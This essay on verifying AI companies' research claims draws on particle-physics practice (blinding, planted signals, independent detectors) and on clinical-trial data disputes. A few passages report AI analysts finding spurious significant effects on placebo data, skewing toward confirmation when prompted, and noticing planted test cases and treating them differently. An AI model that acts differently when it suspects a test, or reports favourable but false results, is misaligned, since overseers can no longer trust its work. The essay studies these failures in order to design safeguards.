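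In 2015, the two largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded more pairs of photons than expected at a mass near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the new particle might be. ATLAS had searched for bumps of various widths at masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*). It expected only about seven background events between 720 and 780 GeV, so a few extra pairs made a noticeable bump.

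The local significance in ATLAS was 3.9 sigma (standard deviations), which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 21,000 that random fluctuation would produce a bump at least that large in that one place. The global significance, which accounts for the roughly 370 independent places where the search could have found such a bump, was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56. The global significance in CMS was 1.6 sigma.

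*Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2017) reports that ATLAS collected about ten times as much data in 2016 and saw no excess at 750 GeV. Better processing alone had reduced the local significance of the 2015 excess from 3.9 to 3.3 sigma. In the combined data from both years, the largest bump in the same search was 2.6 sigma locally but had no global significance, because simulations with no new particle usually produced a bigger bump somewhere.

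Physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Junk and Lyons admit that the number is arbitrary but give good reasons for a strict threshold. Many past effects of three or four sigma disappeared with more data, and without a shared standard, credit would go to whichever rival collaboration had the lowest threshold. Five sigma also keeps false discoveries unlikely when many things are tested. If a company tried 4,000 worthless methods, the chance that any of them would reach five sigma is about 0.1 percent.

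AI companies could often meet this standard. A real fall from 12 to 9 percent would typically reach five sigma with about 5,200 answers per arm, which take little compute to generate. But more answers can't rule out luck in training, so the company would also have to train more than one model per arm.

What counts as "elsewhere" can also be unclear. Junk and Lyons point out that a graduate student may worry about flukes in one analysis, while the head of a search group has to worry about flukes in all the group's analyses. They recommend that anyone who quotes a global p-value say which "elsewhere" it covers. A company should likewise say whether its forty attempts are all the attempts in one project or all the attempts its pipeline ran that year.

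### Blinding

Counting attempts works when the attempts are separate and somebody can list them. Many choices are too small for that, as when an analyst drops a strange batch of data, looks at the result, and puts it back. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes a subtler problem, that people tend to stop looking for mistakes once the answer looks right. His example is the measured lifetimes of B mesons, a type of short-lived particle, which agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 percent of the time. This suggests that some teams had kept working until their number matched the others, though it doesn't show that any single measurement was wrong.

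Blinding means hiding the answer from the analysts until they have fixed their method. When physicists search for a rare event, they work out in advance where it would appear in the data and keep that region, called the hidden signal box, closed. They then choose their selection rules and estimate the background from data outside the box. When they have finished, they open the box and count the events inside.

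This doesn't work for a bump hunt, where nobody knows where to put the box, or for a pipeline set up to find anything interesting. One alternative Junk and Lyons describe is to explore a small part of the data freely, fix the method, apply it to the rest, and leave the explored part out of the final result.

Physicists can hide the result of a precise measurement from analysts by adding a secret offset. In KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, software multiplied the result by a secret +1 or −1 and then added a secret constant. Suppose a company did this with its difference of 3.0 points, using −1 and 4.2. The analysts would see 1.2. If they fixed a bug and the true difference rose to 3.5, they would see 0.7. They could tell that the fix changed the result, but not whether it helped their case. Without the secret sign, they would know the direction of every change, even though they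 didn't know the true difference.

BaBar, a Stanford experiment that compared the decays of B mesons and their antimatter counterparts, also had to disguise its graphs, because anyone could have seen the difference between the two curves. The software flipped one curve and shifted both by a hidden amount. Roodman says the collaboration had reservations about blinding at first but later made it standard practice.

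The decision to unblind matters as much as the offset. At BaBar, colleagues often reviewed an analysis and asked for changes while the answer was still hidden, and the team unblinded only when the reviewers were satisfied. Junk and Lyons add that the collaboration must agree beforehand to accept the result without changing any step. Otherwise, analysts who dislike the unblinded answer can find a reason to keep changing the analysis.

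KTeV and BaBar hid the answer in their own software, so an outsider has to trust them not to have looked. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab had a stronger safeguard. It measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory, so everyone knew which result would attract more attention. Two people outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the wobble to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the exact value secret. Every wobble rate the analysts calculated was therefore off by an unknown factor, and they couldn't correct it by looking in their own files because the frequency wasn't there. In February 2021, after the collaboration had voted to unblind, its members learned the frequency and calculated the real answer.

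### LIGO's fake signal

Blinding guards against analysts' bias towards a particular answer, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a real effect. In September 2010, the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors recorded what looked like two dense objects spiralling into each other. A small group had permission to fake such signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. The other scientists knew that this might happen, but not whether it had.

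They treated the signal as possibly real. They checked the instruments, estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, with the paper ready, they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The exercise tested the whole chain, from the mirrors to the arguments about wording, which checking the software alone could not have done. It was reassuring because the scientists found the signal and were willing to announce it. In a similar test in 2007, they had noticed the planted signal but judged it too weak to claim. Neither test measured how often the scientists would announce a signal when none was there. To measure that, somebody has to give them many cases with no signal.

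### A procedure for a closed pipeline

A company could combine these methods for its citation experiment as follows.

1. The company writes a plan and deposits it with an outside registry before the main experiment begins. This is preregistration. The plan gives the training method, the number of models in each arm, the rule for drawing questions, the definition of an invented citation, the treatment of refusals, the statistical test, the threshold and the point at which the experiment stops. Vaccaro's template for such plans also asks for exact model versions, prompts word for word, and an account of any pilot runs.

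2. It publishes a commitment to the analysis code and to any model that already exists (a fingerprint that would expose a later change), and adds one for each new model as soon as training ends.

3. The pipeline must get a number from the outside party before every run, including pilot runs and runs that later crash. The final report can then say that the winning method was the twenty-third of forty.

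4. After the plan is in place, the outside party draws the test questions. It also shuffles the two models' answers before grading and keeps the list of which answer came from which model.

5. The outside party slips in some known cases. Some are dummies, such as two copies of the same model under different names. Others contain a real difference of known size.

6. Reviewers settle their objections while the labels are still hidden. The company agrees in writing to publish whatever comes out, and only then does the outside party release the labels.

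The dummies are probably the most useful step for the money. If a pipeline with a 5 percent threshold is run honestly, twenty dummies should produce about one false finding. Four or more would happen less than 2 percent of the time, so an outsider who saw four would have good reason to distrust the pipeline's other findings. Gunsilius and colleagues did something similar with data from three published studies. In two they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they added a made-up treatment. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97 percent of cases.

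A company can still let the pipeline try anything, provided that it then tests the winner under the plan and reports the exploration and the test separately.

### How the procedure fails, and what gives it away

The easiest way to cheat is to run the experiment secretly, see which method wins, and then register a plan to test that method. The plan will describe the test accurately but omit the earlier runs. One warning sign is a plan with oddly specific choices and no pilot runs behind them. Another is a higher success rate than the experiments' statistical power predicts. For example, if a company publishes twenty registered experiments, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all twenty will succeed only about 1 percent of the time, even if every effect is real. If outsiders can see the company's computing bills, a third sign is that the bills are too large for the runs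 it registered.

The best protection is new data the company could not have tried beforehand, so the outside party should draw the questions after the plan is fixed. The company should also train new models, because a model that turned out well by chance in training will do well on new questions too. A method with no real benefit that did well by chance in the first test then has a 1.4 percent chance of doing as well again. But the second test should be larger than the first. If the true improvement is exactly 3 points, a second test with 1,000 answers per arm will miss the usual two-sided 5 percent threshold about four times in ten, while one with about 2,200 per arm will miss it one time in ten.

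Late registration is easier to spot, because a reader can compare the date of the plan with the dates of the first runs and the model files, as long as the company can't alter those dates. A plan that excludes data because of a problem nobody could have foreseen, such as one corrupted batch of answers, was probably written after somebody had seen the data. A company can also register on time and quietly change the main outcome later, so the registry should keep every version of the plan.

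Vague plans are probably the most common failure, and they can occur without dishonesty. The plan "We will test whether the method reduces false citations" allows 36 analyses if there are three ways to treat refusals, three definitions of a false citation, two graders and two sets of questions. Even naming the exact quantity to estimate isn't enough. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) named the quantity but left the other choices open in about 5,000 runs with AI analysts. On one dataset, analyses that passed an audit differed on the direction of the effect. Across the three datasets, analysts told most strongly to seek confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts told to be sceptical.

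The plan also has to specify what result would count as support. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to look for the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent reversed its verdict. Bertran and colleagues suggest a good test for vagueness, which is to give the published plan to several AI analysts and see how much their results differ. An editor could run this test on made-up data before the experiment starts, for a few dollars.

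A register fails when a company does runs outside it. A gap in the run numbers is an obvious sign of a missing run, but there is no gap if the company never requested a number. To detect such runs, the outside party needs an independent measure of activity, such as the total computing time on the machines. Even a complete register can be useless if it lists 4,000 runs without showing which ones tested the same idea.

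Blinding fails when the analysts can work out the answer themselves. The company in the example has both models and their answers, so it could match the shuffled answers to their source by comparing the text. Shuffling therefore helps keep an honest team's hopes from biasing its analysis, but it does little to stop a dishonest team. To provide the protection that Muon g-2 had, the outside party would have to withhold something that the company needs and can't reconstruct, such as the correct answers to private test questions. Changes made after unblinding are another warning sign, but sometimes a team finds a real bug late. It should then publish the results from before and after the fix.

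Planted cases don't work as tests if the pipeline detects them, because it may then treat them more carefully than its ordinary work. Gunsilius and colleagues had this problem in early trials, when they gave agents smaller samples of a dataset but left the original description unchanged. The agents detected the mismatch and spent part of their analysis trying to explain it. Before trusting a good score, the outside party should check the logs for signs that the pipeline treated a case as possibly planted.

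## Having a second team repeat the measurement at the same facility

Registering plans and hiding answers from analysts help keep them from fooling themselves, but neither helps when the instrument is wrong. If a clock is late, a blinded team with a perfect plan gets the same bad reading as anyone else, and somebody has to measure again with another clock. Particle physicists can afford a second detector at the Large Hadron Collider, run by different people, though not a second collider.

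### Two detectors on one collider

The beams in a circular collider cross at several points, and each crossing can have its own detector. The Large Hadron Collider has four large detectors. Junk and Lyons explain that physicists avoid building exact copies of a detector, because a technology that suits one measurement may be weak for another.

ATLAS and CMS, for example, measure the energy of photons in different ways. CMS uses crystals and ATLAS uses liquid argon, so a fault in the crystals can't put a bump in the ATLAS data. Each collaboration also has its own members and review, and keeps its results confidential until they are ready. The collaborations don't share statistical advisers either. According to Junk and Lyons, physicists worry that a rival would advise them to quote larger uncertainties to make the rival's result look better.

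Review inside a collaboration is much harsher than ordinary peer review. At CDF, a detector at Fermilab near Chicago, analysts had to answer every question from a working group before they could show a result to outsiders, and even then they had to label it "preliminary". A committee of colleagues who had not done the analysis reviewed the draft paper, and then the whole collaboration did, often more than once. This could take years. Anyone who still disagreed could remove their name from the author list, and readers would take many missing names as a warning. The journal then chose its own referees, who often came from rival collaborations.

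This system worked well for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. ATLAS and CMS announced its discovery on the same day in July 2012. The published ATLAS paper, *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012), reported a significance of 5.9 sigma, and the CMS paper reported 5.0 sigma. Each result was strong enough to count as a discovery without the other, and the two masses were less than 1 GeV apart. A fault in one detector could not explain both. The teams have kept measuring the particle separately. In *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?*, the CMS Collaboration gives a mass of 125.065 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV, and looks forward to combining it with the ATLAS result.

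Two detectors can still show the same fluke, as both did at 750 GeV.

### The loose fibre at Gran Sasso

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos were travelling faster than light. Its detector, in Italy's underground Gran Sasso laboratory, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN through 730 kilometres of rock. They seemed to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The gap was at least five times the stated uncertainty. As Junk and Lyons point out, a gap that large only rules out chance. An unnoticed equipment fault can produce a result of any statistical significance.

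To time the neutrinos, OPERA needed clocks in Switzerland and Italy to agree within a few nanoseconds. A GPS receiver on the surface at Gran Sasso sent a time signal down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The team measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007, then subtracted that delay from the neutrino data it collected from 2009 to 2011.

The corrected version of Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, describes two timing faults. In December 2011, the team measured the delay again and found that it had grown by 73 nanoseconds, but they did not find the cause until mid-February. An optical cable was not properly connected, so less light reached the device that converted it into an electrical signal. The weaker signal took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock, which set the clock late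 and made the neutrinos look early. When the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to within 2 nanoseconds of its 2006 value. The master clock was also ticking slightly too fast, which had partly offset the first fault. After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11, so they agreed with the speed of light.

OPERA had already repeated its measurement in autumn 2011, with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. That removed several possible objections to the original analysis, but the time signal came through the same badly connected cable.

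The team also used LVD, a neighbouring experiment's detector 160 metres away, to find out how long the cable had been loose. Some muons from cosmic rays travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA and then LVD. The difference between the times that the two detectors recorded for the same muon jumped by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all the neutrino data.

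ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the same beam. It recorded only seven events, but that was enough because each pulse lasted about 3 nanoseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that the neutrinos arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. OPERA had already found its loose cable when this paper appeared in March 2012, so ICARUS only confirmed the explanation.

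ICARUS shared the beam and the GPS link with OPERA, but it had its own light sensors and electronics and had calibrated its own underground time signal. A fault in the shared equipment would have caused the same error in both experiments, so ICARUS's normal result pointed to a fault in something that only OPERA used. If ICARUS had also found the neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, physicists would have had to suspect the GPS link before doubting relativity.

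ICARUS had already made another check that didn't need a precise clock, so a loose cable could not have affected it. Two theorists, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow, had argued that neutrinos moving faster than light would lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for such pairs and found none. If their argument was right, any excess over the speed of light had to be about a thousand times smaller than the one OPERA had reported.

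### The mass of the W boson

The second case, which is still unresolved, concerns the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022, the CDF collaboration published a value of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts about 80,357 ± 6 MeV. The gap is nearly seven times the combined uncertainty. If it is real, unknown particles are probably responsible.

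CDF had a partner on the same collider, a detector called D0, but D0's measurement was not precise enough to settle the matter. Neither detector could take more data, because the collider, the Tevatron, had shut down in 2011. Physicists therefore had to compare CDF's result with results from other machines. Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, list them:

| Experiment | Collider | W mass (MeV) |
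|---|---|---|
| Four LEP experiments combined | LEP | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | Tevatron | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | Large Hadron Collider | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | Large Hadron Collider | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | Large Hadron Collider | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| CDF | Tevatron | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |

The ATLAS value is from *Measurement of the W-boson mass and width with the ATLAS detector* (2024), a new analysis of data from 2011. CDF's result had prompted ATLAS to revisit its earlier work, according to the CERN Courier.

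The CMS value is the strongest evidence against CDF's, because it is nearly as precise. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) is based on more than 100 million W decays, compared with CDF's 4 million. The analysts used a random offset of up to 500 MeV to hide the answer from themselves until the method was final. They also tested the method on the Z boson, whose mass physicists already knew very precisely. A Z can decay into two detectable muons, while a W decays into one muon and a neutrino that the detector can't detect. So the analysts ignored one of the two muons, treated the Z as if it were a W, and got the right mass.

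In May 2026, a working group with experts from CDF and competing experiments updated its comparison of the measurements. If all the measurements were sound, they would disagree at least this much only 0.06 percent of the time. Without CDF, the figure is 96.9 percent. The current world average of 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV excludes CDF's measurement.

The W masses published by CDF and CMS are 5.4 sigma apart, but this slightly overstates the conflict because the experiments used different models of how the particles inside a proton share its momentum. Any measurement of the W mass in proton collisions needs such a model. Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, give CDF's value under the model that the working group applied to all the experiments as 80,432 ± 16 MeV, which is almost 4 sigma from the others.

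Nobody has found a mistake in CDF's work. Fermilab's *New results from the CMS experiment*, a press release from September 2024, announced that CMS had put the mystery "to rest", but Ashutosh Kotwal, a member of CDF, told Duke Today (2025) that it was too early to declare the case closed. Kotwal has studied whether defects in the geometry of CDF's drift chamber, which tracked charged particles, could have biased the result. ATLAS and CMS use the same accelerator and may have reasoned alike in designing their analyses, so the physicist Matt Strassler (2024) considers it conceivable, though far from plausible, that they made the same mistake. The theoretical models are a more worrying common factor. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes how to reduce this problem by publishing the measured muon data separately from the model, so that physicists can extract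 the mass again when the models improve.

CDF's result is probably wrong, since five other results from three colliders agree with one another. But Strassler may be right that nobody will ever learn why. OPERA's team could go underground and check a connector, whereas CDF's team can only study its records. If a company deletes a model after publishing a finding about it, later checkers will also have only records to study.

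### Shared causes of error

Two checks are independent if one missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Even checks run by separate staff in separate buildings are not independent if the same cause could make both fail.

Junk and Lyons give the embarrassing example of the Θ⁺, a supposed particle made of five quarks, for which four experiments reported evidence at four to five sigma in 2003. Six more experiments supported it over the next couple of years. Then larger experiments found no sign of it, including one that repeated its own earlier work with far more data, and physicists concluded that the particle did not exist. Possible reasons for the early results include poor estimates of the background and teams choosing which events to keep while they could see how their choices affected the result. Analysts working with different equipment could still share bad habits.

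The effect of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two checks misses a certain error 20 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, both miss it

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time.

Now suppose that half the time the checks fail or succeed together, and the other half they are independent. Then both miss it

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12 percent of the time.

The second check cut the misses from 20 percent to 12, rather than to the expected 4. Adding a third check with the same shared cause of failure lowers them only to 10.4 percent, and no number of such checks can get below 10 percent. Replacing the second check with one that fails for different reasons would be much better.

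### A second team inside a company

A company that won't let outsiders run its pipeline can still copy part of this arrangement by asking a second internal team to repeat the experiment. In the running example, the first team reports that a new training method cut invented citations from 12 to 9 percent. The second team should get a written description of the method and the definition of an invented citation, but not the first team's code or results. How much its work adds depends on what it does for itself:

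| Possible cause of a false result | What the second team should do |
|---|---|
| One lucky training run | Train several new models per arm |
| A bug in the grading script | Write its own script from the definition |
| An AI grader that misjudges some citations | Use a different model, and have people check a sample |
| Questions that happen to favour the new method | Use new questions |
| Pressure to agree | Report to a different manager, with a right to publish |

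Some causes of error will remain because both teams will probably start from the same base model and train on the same machines, as OPERA and ICARUS used the same beam. The teams should list what they share in the report, so that readers can see which faults the repetition could not have exposed. Removing most of those faults requires rebuilding the experiment elsewhere.

Neither team should also see the other's result before finishing its own, since it might stop looking for bugs once the two numbers match. Each team can deposit its result with the outside registry before the results are shared. If the results disagree, the teams should publish both numbers before looking for the reason, as the W-mass experiments have done.

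A company that can't afford two full teams should first pay to have the models retrained. Rerunning the first team's statistics is cheaper but will rarely reveal much.

### AI reviewers

Companies will be tempted to give the second team's job to AI systems, which can review an experiment overnight. Several AI reviewers may seem independent yet overlook the same things if they learned from much the same text and their makers trained them to please similar raters.

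Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose scientific hypotheses in two fields, and the models converged on similar ideas. They suggest that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. They also argue that adding an AI critic doesn't fix this, because the critic can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced. A model trained on another model's output can also inherit its biases, even when no single output reveals them, so two products with different names may share the same biases.

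This evidence is indirect because it concerns whether AI systems propose similar hypotheses, not whether they miss the same bugs. Bertran and colleagues also found that AI analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same dataset. But disagreement about how to analyse data doesn't show that the systems would catch each other's mistakes. The AI reviewer that passed most of the reports in Miao and colleagues' study would probably pass them again on a second reading.

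A company can test how independent its reviewers are by planting one error in each of 100 reports and giving them all to two reviewers. If each reviewer misses 20 errors, independent reviewers should both miss about 4 of the same ones. If they both miss the same 12, they have the problem in the calculation above. This test can also change which reviewer the company should pick. A third reviewer that misses 30 errors is weaker than the second, but if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, it is a better partner for the first because the two will jointly miss only about 6.

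The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including both flaws in the experiment's design and typos in the code. Human reviewers should take the same test, since colleagues who trained together may also share blind spots.

### Two teams with one employer

One objection is that both teams work for the company. If the finding helps to sell a product or reassure a regulator, the second team's salaries and shares depend on it as much as the first team's do. Management can also keep a disagreement from being published, and an employee who proves a colleague's product claim wrong may just become unpopular. ATLAS and CMS both work at CERN and both want discoveries, but their members come from many universities and institutes, and a physicist who proves the other team wrong becomes famous.

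The objection is strong when the concern is deliberate deception. If executives want a false result to stand, a second team that reports to them offers outsiders little protection. The objection is much weaker when the concern is honest mistakes. Nobody at OPERA stood to gain from the loose cable, and a second team with the same employer but a different cable would have had a good chance of exposing it. Companies also have reasons to want their mistakes found, since they may be about to spend a lot of money on a training method that doesn't work.

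Institutions can publish evidence against their own results. Fermilab, which ran the collider behind CDF's measurement, promoted the CMS result that contradicted it. That was easier because CMS was a separate collaboration that could publish without CDF's permission. A company can imitate this by giving the second team a written right to publish its result within, say, 60 days. Management could remove trade secrets but not the measured value or the conclusion. The company can also pay the team the same whether or not it confirms a finding, and let employees take their names off a report they don't believe.

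Outsiders can judge how much weight to give a second team's confirmations by counting its published disagreements. Suppose 10 percent of a company's findings contain a serious error and its second team catches 80 percent of those. Then about 8 percent of the repetitions should end in disagreement. If every result were published, the chance of seeing 50 confirmations and no disagreements would be about 1.5 percent. A company with that record either makes far fewer mistakes than assumed, has a second team that isn't finding them, or isn't publishing the disagreements. Before giving much weight to "independently confirmed by an internal team", an editor should ask for a finding that the team failed to confirm.

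## Obtaining the underlying data: what the disputes over clinical trials showed

An outsider who can't repeat an experiment can still ask for the data it produced. The longest-running disputes over such requests are in medicine, where usually only one party runs a given drug trial. A large trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the company that hopes to sell the drug is normally the only one willing to pay. If the trial succeeds, repeating it becomes harder, because doctors are reluctant to give patients a placebo once they believe a drug works. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients for a second trial.

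The evidence from a trial comes in layers, and most readers see only the first:

| Layer | What it contains | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | About ten pages, written to make a case | A weak design or the wrong statistics |
| Clinical study report | The company's full account for regulators, often thousands of pages, with the plan, the tables and descriptions of serious harms | Outcomes that the article left out or swapped |
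| Patient-level data | Values for each patient, and the forms that doctors filled in | Mistakes in the analysis, and harms filed under the wrong name |

In the company's citation experiment, the bottom layer would be the 2,000 graded answers and the run logs.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche, to prepare for a pandemic. Britain alone spent about £424 million. The main evidence that the drug prevented serious illness was a Roche-supported 2003 paper that pooled ten of the company's trials. It reported that, among patients with confirmed influenza, Tamiflu cut hospital admissions from 1.7 to 0.7 percent. According to the BMJ, a British medical journal, major health organisations relied on this paper when they advised stockpiling.

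Eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. In 2009, Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out to Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's review of Tamiflu had relied on the pooled paper. The Cochrane reviewers asked the paper's authors for the data, and the authors referred the reviewers to Roche. Roche offered some data under a secrecy agreement that would have stopped the reviewers from even mentioning the agreement, and they declined to sign. Their next update left out the eight trials and no longer concluded that Tamiflu prevented complications. Roche then publicly promised the full study reports but supplied only parts of them.

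The reviewers got their first full reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that they found inconsistencies between these reports and the published papers, and possible under-reporting of side effects. For example, of the two most-cited papers on treatment with Tamiflu, one reported no serious adverse events related to the drug and the other didn't mention serious adverse events. The study reports for those trials listed ten patients with serious adverse events and classified three of the cases as possibly related to Tamiflu.

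The BMJ meanwhile made the dispute embarrassing for Roche by publishing its editor's letter to a member of the company's board (Godlee, 2012, *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*). GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a competing flu drug, had just promised to share trial data with researchers who had a reasonable question, a protocol and a commitment to publish, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*. In April 2013, more than three years after the first request, Roche offered Cochrane the reports of all 74 of its Tamiflu trials, but it would first edit them to protect patients' confidentiality and its own "legitimate commercial interests" (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*).

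A year later, the reviewers published their results and put 107 study reports from both companies online for anyone to read (Jefferson, Doshi and Heneghan, 2014, *Complete set of 107 full clinical study reports are made available*). *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but did not measurably reduce hospital admissions (the estimated difference was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.78 to 0.91). For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. In prevention trials, there was one extra psychiatric problem for every 94 people.

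The study reports also showed how the trials had defined their outcomes. Tamiflu seemed to reduce pneumonia, but mostly in trials where patients reported the pneumonia themselves and nobody confirmed it. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant. Readers of the journal articles couldn't have known that the form mattered.

Full access to the data didn't end the dispute. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues published another analysis of Roche's trials in *The Lancet*, with funding from Roche. They focused on patients with confirmed influenza and found that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by 63 percent. The Cochrane group had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, partly because it suspected that the drug affected the antibody test for infection. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*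 describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day. It also cites observational studies in which severely ill patients who took Tamiflu were less likely to die, though no randomised trials had tested that.

Cochrane's answer is a reasonable one to prefer for a doctor who treats patients without testing them, and Dobson's question is fair for a hospital that tests everybody. In 2009, outsiders couldn't check either answer because they didn't have the full reports of the mostly unpublished trials behind the pooled paper.

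### Study 329

Study 329 shows what outsiders can learn from individual patients' records. In it, the company that is now GSK compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older drug and a placebo. The trial lasted eight weeks and included 275 adolescents with major depression, according to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* The 2001 paper on the trial, by Martin Keller and colleagues, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

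The trial's protocol had named two main measures of success, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on either. The paper emphasised other measures on which the drug did significantly beat the placebo. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports, based on documents released in a lawsuit, that a writer at a medical communications company produced all the paper's drafts with limited input from the named authors. The named authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

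Outsiders got the data largely because of legal pressure. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over the misreporting of its paroxetine trials. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014), in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, note that GSK has had to post the results of all its trials online. In 2012, the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

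In 2015, a team led by Joanna Le Noury published a reanalysis in the BMJ that followed the original protocol. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. To study harms, the team needed the forms that doctors had filled in during the trial. GSK let them read these only through a remote computer screen, one window at a time, and they spent about 1,000 hours on the work. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that they covered the forms for 34 percent of the 275 participants. The team moved some events from mild-sounding categories, such as mood lability, to suicidality. They concluded that the trial had not shown paroxetine to be effective or safe.

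The finding on efficacy is very strong, because anyone can compare the paper with the protocol and the totals. The finding on harms depends more on judgement, because someone had to decide what each doctor's note meant, and the team read only a third of the forms. Some of the team had worked as paid experts for people suing GSK. But the team published its data and explained how it had recoded the events, so GSK or anyone else could challenge individual decisions.

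The journal put no notice on the 2001 paper for another ten years. On September 30, 2025, it added an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal investigates. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor, complained that the notice didn't say what the concerns were. By then, other papers had cited the study 451 times, sometimes approvingly.

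A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good or service under the relevant law. The ruling did not address whether the paper was right. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal's review was still under way. An editor who publishes a company's AI finding should therefore agree with the authors in advance on what will happen if a reanalysis contradicts it.

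### How often access changes the answer

Tamiflu and Study 329 became famous because the data contradicted the papers, so they are weak evidence about the usual case. Ebrahim and colleagues, in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), looked for every published reanalysis of a trial's patient-level data and found only 37. Thirteen of them, or 35 percent, reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. But people may be more likely to publish a reanalysis when it finds something new, and only five of the 37 were done by entirely independent teams. In nine of the thirteen, the new conclusion was that more patients should get the treatment, a result that a hostile critic would be unlikely to look for.

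Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by choosing the trials before asking for data. They chose 37 trials from the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that required authors to share data. They obtained data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two of the other three contained errors that didn't change the conclusion, and the third didn't describe its methods well enough for its results to be reproduced.

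This is reassuring about the 17 trials but doesn't cover the 20 whose data never arrived. The share of all 37 that would have reproduced could be anywhere from 38 percent, if all 20 failed, to 92 percent, if none did. Authors with tidy files may also have been more likely to reply.

Weaker policies produce much less data. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, studied 487 trials published in three leading medical journals that required authors to state whether they would share data. In 334 articles, the authors declared that they would, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal website. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 trials from before a similar policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and data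 sharing. Promises to share on request also produce little data. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, emailed requests for the data from 38 articles whose authors had indicated that it was available, and received data for six.

Sometimes the authors don't have the data themselves. In 2020, researchers had to retract two prominent Covid-19 papers after Surgisphere, the company that had supplied the hospital records, refused to let auditors see them.

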